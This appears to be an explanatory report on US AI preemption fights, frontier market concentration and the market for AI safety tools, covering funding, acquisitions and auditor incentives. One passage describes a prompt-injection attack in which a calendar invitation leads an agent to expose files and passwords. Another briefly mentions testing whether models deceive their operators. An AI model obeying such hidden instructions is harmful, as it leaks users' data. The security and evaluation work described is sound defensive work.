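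Investors have mostly wanted fewer state rules. Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that favours a single national framework over state laws. Anthropic has since given $20 million to an opposing group. Venture investors would profit if start-ups beat the incumbents, so their opposition is some evidence that the rules would hurt start-ups. But many also own shares in frontier developers, which weakens that evidence.

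### Will federal law override the states?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrode the states' AI laws, though the industry and the White House had been seeking one for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

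An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make legislators more cautious. A frontier AI bill in Utah died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI went to court over Colorado's 2024 act before the state replaced it. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

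Congress has come closer to a bargain. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, the largest developers would face audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. SB 53 already covers risk transparency and incident reports. By mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

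On 19 November Trahan proposed a "floor" instead that would leave stronger state laws in place and override weaker ones. Her party takes control of the House in January 2027. CCIA wants a single federal rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A single federal rulebook would help small firms most where it replaces state rules that apply to them. Suppose ten states each pass a law on AI hiring tools that costs a seller $100,000 a year to follow. A start-up that sells in all ten would pay $1 million a year, compared with $100,000 under a single federal law with the same requirements. Ten state copies of SB 53 would cost that start-up nothing because they wouldn't apply to it, and a large developer could reuse most of one safety plan in every state. Pre-empting state disclosure laws would therefore mainly help the largest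 developers, while pre-empting state rules on deployers could help start-ups considerably.

### How concentrated would the frontier be without any rules?

Investment in frontier AI is very concentrated because competing is expensive. SB 53 had been in force for only a month when three companies raised most of the world's start-up money in February 2026, so it can't explain why investors favoured so few firms.

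The formula Sheldon used for seed companies, $N = \sqrt{S/\sigma}$, gives a rough idea of how much rules could reduce the number of firms in a market. Here $N$ is the number of firms, $S$ is customers' spending and $\sigma$ is the cost of entry. If customers spend $100 billion a year and entry costs $5 billion, the market has room for about 4.5 firms. A disclosure law that cost each firm $10 million would reduce that number by 0.1%. A rule would have to add almost $1.2 billion to the cost of entry to reduce it by 10%.

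Slow approval before release could cost that much. Three months of delay on a $5 billion investment costs about $190 million at a 15% annual return, which would reduce the number of firms by about 2%. Rivals' progress during the delay causes a larger loss. If a model earns its money evenly over the year before a better one replaces it, a three-month wait removes a quarter of its revenue. An established developer can sell its previous model in the meantime, but a newcomer has no earlier model to sell.

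These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out companies that follow a few months behind the frontier at much lower cost, often with open-weight models. Those companies are probably the main limit on what the leaders can charge. A rule that took those models off the market could therefore strengthen the frontier developers far more than SB 53 does, even if it required no licences and cost little to comply with.

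## Do safety laws create the demand for AI safety tools?

Safety laws create some of the demand for AI safety tools, but companies' worries about attacks, errors and reputation seem to have created more of it so far. Investors have put much more money into tools that protect AI systems from attackers than into software that helps firms comply with the law. Laws could matter most for independent tests of catastrophic risks, which few customers would otherwise buy, but existing laws rarely require such tests.

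### What safety suppliers sell

| Product | What it does | Main buyers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Measures how well a model or product works and whether a change made it worse | Companies that build AI products | Braintrust, LMArena |
| Red-teaming | Attacks a system to find its weaknesses | Frontier developers, security teams | Gray Swan, Dreadnode |
| Monitoring | Records what a system does in use and flags odd behaviour | Companies that run AI in daily work | Fiddler |
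| Agent security | Limits what an AI agent can reach and blocks malicious instructions | Corporate security departments | Zenity, Noma Security |
| Interpretability | Examines a model's internal workings to explain or change its behaviour | Model developers | Goodfire |
| Governance software | Lists a firm's AI systems, the rules that apply and the evidence of compliance | Legal and compliance departments | Credo AI |
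| Audit | Checks a system against a standard or a law | Regulated firms, public bodies | BSI, the British standards body |
| Insurance | Pays for losses that AI causes | Firms that use or sell AI | Specialist and general insurers |

An AI agent is software that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks for someone, such as reading files or sending messages. Attackers can hide instructions in something the agent reads. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent processes a calendar invitation and then exposes files and passwords. The agent has permission for every step, so a tool that checks only permissions would miss the attack. Zenity's software learns what each agent is supposed to do and sets limits accordingly.

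Dreadnode's software runs more than 100 known attacks on a model before a company deploys it, and ranks the weaknesses by severity. Fiddler's software monitors agents in use, traces their decisions and keeps records for auditors, according to Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*. The same records can help a security team investigate a break-in or a lawyer answer a regulator, so it is hard to tell from a sale of monitoring software why the customer wanted it.

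### How big is the market?

Investors put $1.1 billion into safety technology in 2025, up from $792 million in 2024, according to *Safety Tech Market Value Exceeded $1 Billion in 2025* by Paladin Capital Group, which invests in the sector. More than $927 million of it went to AI safety, security and assurance. The title is misleading because the $1.1 billion is money raised, not the market's value.

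The annual report's definition also changed. Earlier editions covered tools that protect people online, but the 2025 edition also had to cover identity, financial fraud and AI assurance, according to PUBLIC, the consultancy that worked on it with Paladin. Paladin Capital Group's *Annual Report Finds 14% Year-on-Year Increase* (2024) put investment at $6.3 billion under the older definition. That must be a total for several years, since the next edition gives $792 million for 2024 alone.

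The total changes far more if it includes frontier developers that describe safety as their purpose. Safe Superintelligence raised about $2 billion in 2025, and Anthropic announced funding rounds of $3.5 billion in March and $13 billion in September.

| What counts as safety investment | 2025 total |
|---|---|
| Paladin's total without the AI category | About $0.17 billion |
| Paladin's total | $1.1 billion |
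| Paladin's total and Safe Superintelligence | About $3.1 billion |
| Paladin's total, Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic | About $19.6 billion |

Anthropic spends most of its money on building and running models, so the last row is a poor measure of spending on safety. The second row also includes firms that may not be safety firms. *AI Safety* (2026), by New Market Pitch, a market-research blog that collects company announcements, lists six funding rounds from the first half of 2026 that total $519 million. Of that, $150 million went to LMArena, which ranks models by users' preferences, and $80 million went to Braintrust, which helps companies notice when a product has got worse. Counting these two as quality-control firms instead would cut the total by 44%.

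The British government measures the AI assurance industry's output instead of investment in it. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain and added £1.01 billion to the economy. Only 84 of them specialised in assurance, and these added £360 million. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 firms with other main businesses and 33 companies that had adopted AI themselves. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) draws on the same research but counts 161 UK-based assurance firms.

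DSIT, which wants the sector to grow, has published forecasts that vary as much as its counts. In its 2024 report, it forecast that the sector would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent growth continued, which implies about 18% a year. In its roadmap, it forecast £18.8 billion if Britain removes the barriers to AI adoption, or about 30% a year.

### Why would a company buy a safety tool without a law?

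Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that companies already treat AI risk as business risk. They describe the value of an AI project to a company as

$$RAV = E(X) - \lambda\,\sigma(X),$$

where $E(X)$ is the expected profit, $\sigma(X)$ is how widely the profit could vary and $\lambda$ is how much the company dislikes that variation.

Suppose a bank expects an AI agent to earn it €2 million a year, with a $\sigma$ of €1.5 million and a $\lambda$ of 1. The project is worth 2 − 1.5 = €0.5 million to the bank. A monitoring tool that costs €0.3 million a year and halves $\sigma$ raises that value to 2 − 0.3 − 0.75 = €0.95 million, so the bank would buy the tool even if no law required it.

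Now suppose another tool, at the same price, would prevent €1 million of harm to people who can't prove that the bank caused it. That harm isn't in the bank's $E(X)$, so the bank wouldn't buy the tool, which would lower the project's value from €0.5 million to €0.2 million. If a law added expected fines of €0.4 million that the tool would prevent, the project would be worth €0.1 million without the tool and €0.2 million with it, so the bank would buy it. Laws should therefore increase demand most where AI harms people other than its buyer.

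### Attacks, customers and insurers

Companies that sell safety tools mostly talk about attacks. F5, a network security company, gave attacks on agents as its reason for buying Zenity. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, mentioned regulators when he announced the purchase of Fiddler, but he also mentioned company boards and argued that customers will run more agents if they are sure they can stop them. These are sales pitches, but sellers have good reason to learn what their customers care about.

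Business customers' requirements also create demand for safety tools. In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, as part of an effort to help corporate customers reduce the risks of using AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). DSIT found that most British buyers of assurance wanted to protect their reputation. For defence buyers, techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* lists the military advantage of effective AI, the danger of costly errors, policy requirements and the need to check AI companies' claims about their products.

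Insurers could create demand by charging less to firms with good safeguards, or by refusing to cover firms without them. Tomei and colleagues point to insurance against cyberattacks, where insurers already do both. AI is harder to insure because many companies use the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from all of them at once, and because it is unclear who is liable for AI's mistakes. The demand that insurers create also depends partly on the law, since a company needs less cover if the courts would not make it pay.

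Some demand clearly comes from law. Age checks are now compulsory in Britain, Australia, the EU and more than 20 American states, according to Paladin, and identity and age assurance has become the third-largest category of safety investment. But all the categories other than AI received only about $173 million combined in 2025, so identity and age assurance can have received at most about half of that. DSIT also reports that more British buyers of AI assurance are looking to foreign laws, including the EU AI Act and New York City's law on bias audits.

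New York City's law shows that even a legal duty may bring suppliers few customers. Since July 2023 the city has required employers to have an independent auditor check for bias in software they rely on heavily to choose whom to hire or promote. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for published audits from 391 employers and found them for only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered, so some of the others may have been exempt and some may have ignored the law.

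### Governance software and security tools

AI security companies attract much more investment than companies selling software for complying with AI laws, which suggests that legal duties are not the main source of demand. Credo AI, the best-known governance company, raised $21 million in July 2024, bringing its total to about $41 million, according to New Market Pitch. A year later Noma Security, which protects AI agents, raised $100 million in a single round. Its competitor WitnessAI raised $58 million in January 2026. Another agent-security firm launched with more than Credo AI's total, according to *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026).

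Funding is an imperfect measure of demand. Governance software may cost less to build, and a company can earn a lot without raising much. Customers can also extend the compliance software they already use, or wait for their cloud provider to add the features. A privacy supplier like OneTrust could take much of the new business without raising new venture funding.

Unfamiliarity with compliance checks is not the explanation, at least in Britain. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 94% were familiar with compliance audits and 61% with conformity assessments, the checks that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, though only 35% had heard of red-teaming. But just 44% felt comfortable showing that their AI complied with existing British rules, which suggests that many firms still have compliance work to do.

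### Did funding fall when the rules were delayed or disputed?

Nobody seems to have measured whether safety laws create demand for AI safety tools. Paladin's figures are annual, so they can't isolate investment in the last six weeks of 2025, when both the proposal to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties and President Trump's order against state AI laws came out.

The delay does not seem to have deterred investors in security and evaluation firms. WitnessAI and LMArena announced funding rounds in January 2026, and Goodfire and Braintrust did so in February. Investors may have agreed to some of these deals before the two announcements, but other deals came much later, including AIR Security's $50 million in September, after the delay had become law. These firms sell few products that the high-risk duties would have required, so the delay gave their investors little reason to leave.

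Any effect should be easiest to see in governance software. But New Market Pitch lists no round for Credo AI after July 2024, the month before the AI Act entered into force. The lull began well before the delay, so the delay could at most have prolonged it. One company's fundraising is weak evidence, and the boom in AI investment could hide a drop in investment in a small category.

### How laws unlock budgets inside companies

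Laws may affect what companies spend on their own staff more than what they buy. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work in companies, such as testing models for bias. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often give this work low priority.

Staff said they could win more support by making the work less laborious, appealing to long-term profit and reputation, pointing to customer demand, or citing current and future laws. The legal argument worked best in companies that already had legal and compliance departments. Staff at start-ups found it harder to get any support because their companies were struggling to survive.

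Safety laws can create demand before anyone enforces them. Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of regulation often led companies to write policies, create specialist jobs and set aside money. Some of the AI Act's effect on spending may therefore have come before the delay. But if companies learn to expect delays, they may prepare less for the next law.

The evidence comes mainly from what people told researchers. Of the studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. A manager who credits the law for a bigger budget may be right, but to check, a researcher would need to compare the company with a similar one that the law did not cover. Most of the studies concern older AI systems that make predictions, so the findings may not apply to companies building chatbots and agents. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, which has an interest in how governments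 regulate AI.

A bigger budget may also pay only for paperwork. Deng and colleagues compare responsible AI with American anti-discrimination law, under which companies set up personnel procedures that courts accepted as proof of good faith, even where little else had changed. Europe's cookie banners are a similar case. The tools can also be faulty. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

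### Who is buying the suppliers?

Larger companies have bought many of the best-known suppliers. In 2025 Check Point bought Lakera, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and F5 bought CalypsoAI. All three buyers sell network security. Of the 426 security deals SecurityWeek counted that year, 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024.

Acquisitions continued in 2026. In June, SailPoint bought the agent-security firm Entro for a reported $200 million (Deutscher, 2026, *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*). The same month, Cisco announced plans to buy WideField Security, having already bought Galileo and Astrix Security (Kovar, 2026, *Cisco Bets On WideField Security Acquisition To Tackle Agentic AI Security Gap*). In August, Fortinet bought Virtue AI (Kerravala, 2026, *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*), and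 Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI, which sells both security and governance tools (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*). In November, CrowdStrike agreed to pay a reported $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode. With F5's $700 million deal for Zenity in December, the four deals with known prices total about $1.4 billion, more than investors put into Paladin's entire safety sector in 2025.

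An acquisition can spread a tool quickly. Suppose a start-up sells red-teaming software to 200 companies. A security company with 20,000 customers buys the start-up and adds the software to its main product. If one customer in ten switches it on, 2,000 companies will use it. High acquisition prices also encourage investors to fund new suppliers, as they did with AIR Security.

The same purchase makes business harder for the remaining independent suppliers, because they now have to sell for $50,000 what customers can get as part of a larger package. New firms may already be finding it harder to start. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* reports that the share of deals involving firms raising money for the first time fell from 68% in 2025 to 33% in the first part of 2026. This is weak evidence, because it is a blog's count of a small market.

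The buyer's identity also matters. CrowdStrike does not compete with the developers whose models Dreadnode tests, so it has little reason to go easy on them. Promptfoo's customers could use it to compare OpenAI's models with those of rivals, and now that OpenAI is the buyer, they may wonder whether the comparison is fair. OpenAI said it would continue the open-source version while building the software into Frontier, its platform for companies that run agents. Outsiders can inspect open-source code for bias, which reduces the concern as long as OpenAI keeps that version up to date. Other developers may follow, since *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Anthropic and Cohere among the companies that announced significant security deals in October 2026.

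### What the market may not supply

Companies buy tools that protect them. They have less reason to pay for a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because most of the victims would be strangers. Such tests also have few possible customers. As a hypothetical example, if eight frontier developers each spent $2 million a year on them, suppliers would earn $16 million. If 5,000 companies each spent $50,000 a year on securing their agents, suppliers would earn $250 million. Investors face a similar choice between a small market and a much larger one.

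Non-profits and governments do much of the testing for extreme risks. METR, a Californian non-profit, studies what frontier models can do without human help and whether developers' safeguards would contain them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and can draw on secret government knowledge that a private firm would not have. Neither depends on selling tests to developers, but both need developers' cooperation to examine a model before release.

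The division is not complete. Gray Swan, which raised $40 million in May 2026, says Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its red-teaming platform. Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive their operators, said in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and would begin by selling tools that monitor agents. Selling these tools could pay for more research, or it could draw researchers towards the problems that corporate customers will pay to solve.

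Laws could increase demand for independent tests by requiring them, but few do. Most makers of high-risk systems on the AI Act's Annex III list may assess their own products. The Act requires outside assessors mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed them, such as many medical devices. California's legislature removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it.

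### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Even compulsory audits would do little good if auditors had reason to overlook problems. Deng and colleagues point out that when a company pays an outside evaluator, the company chooses what to assess and controls the terms.

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $1 million from a developer over the next five years and finds a serious flaw. If it reports the flaw, there is a 50% chance that the developer will hire someone else, so reporting it costs the auditor $500,000 on average. If it says nothing, there is a 5% chance that the flaw will cause an accident that people blame on the audit, which would cost the auditor $5 million in other business. Silence costs $250,000 on average, so the auditor says nothing.

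A regulator could change this by rechecking one audit in ten and banning auditors who had missed an obvious flaw. If a ban also cost $5 million, staying silent would cost the auditor about $750,000 on average, so the auditor would do better to report the flaw. Or the regulator could choose the auditor, so that the developer could not punish an honest one.

These reforms have worked elsewhere. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked their work. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. But judging whether an AI model is safe is harder than measuring pollution, and even an honest auditor could miss a flaw.

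### Accredited verifiers and mandatory audits

Some proposals would have the government supervise private verifiers instead of inspecting AI itself. Tomei and colleagues discuss "regulatory markets", an idea from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy services from one of these regulators but could choose which. Under California's SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, certification would have been voluntary, but developers certified by a state-approved private body would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm their models caused.

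Both designs would create a market for verification, and competition might lead verifiers to find cheaper and better tests. It might also make them lenient, since a developer that can choose its verifier will prefer an easy one. The government would have to check verifiers' results and withdraw licences from bad verifiers, which takes much of the expertise it was hoping to get from them. The protection from lawsuits in SB 813 would have made careless certification more harmful, because victims would have had less chance of compensation.

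A mandatory audit creates demand more simply. Either SB 1047 or the June 2026 draft in Congress would have guaranteed auditors customers, but only a handful.

There may not be enough good auditors to meet such a duty. According to Britain's roadmap, auditors struggle to find staff with the right mix of skills and to get information from the companies they assess. No organisation accredited by the national accreditation service issues certificates of competence in AI assurance. DSIT considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods that auditors use, and accrediting whole firms. It judged the market too immature for the last two and chose to start building a profession. It also created an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

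In mid-2026, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reported that the AI assurance field still had no professional body or agreed skills framework. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, runs a project called *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*. Its questions for 2026 include what would create real demand for outside assurance instead of compliance for show.

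Accreditation could also favour large suppliers, much as compliance costs favour large developers. DSIT notes that certifying security products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, takes six months to a year on average, and that many firms have opted out because of the cost. A law requiring accredited audits could therefore increase spending on AI safety while leaving most of the work to a few large auditing firms.
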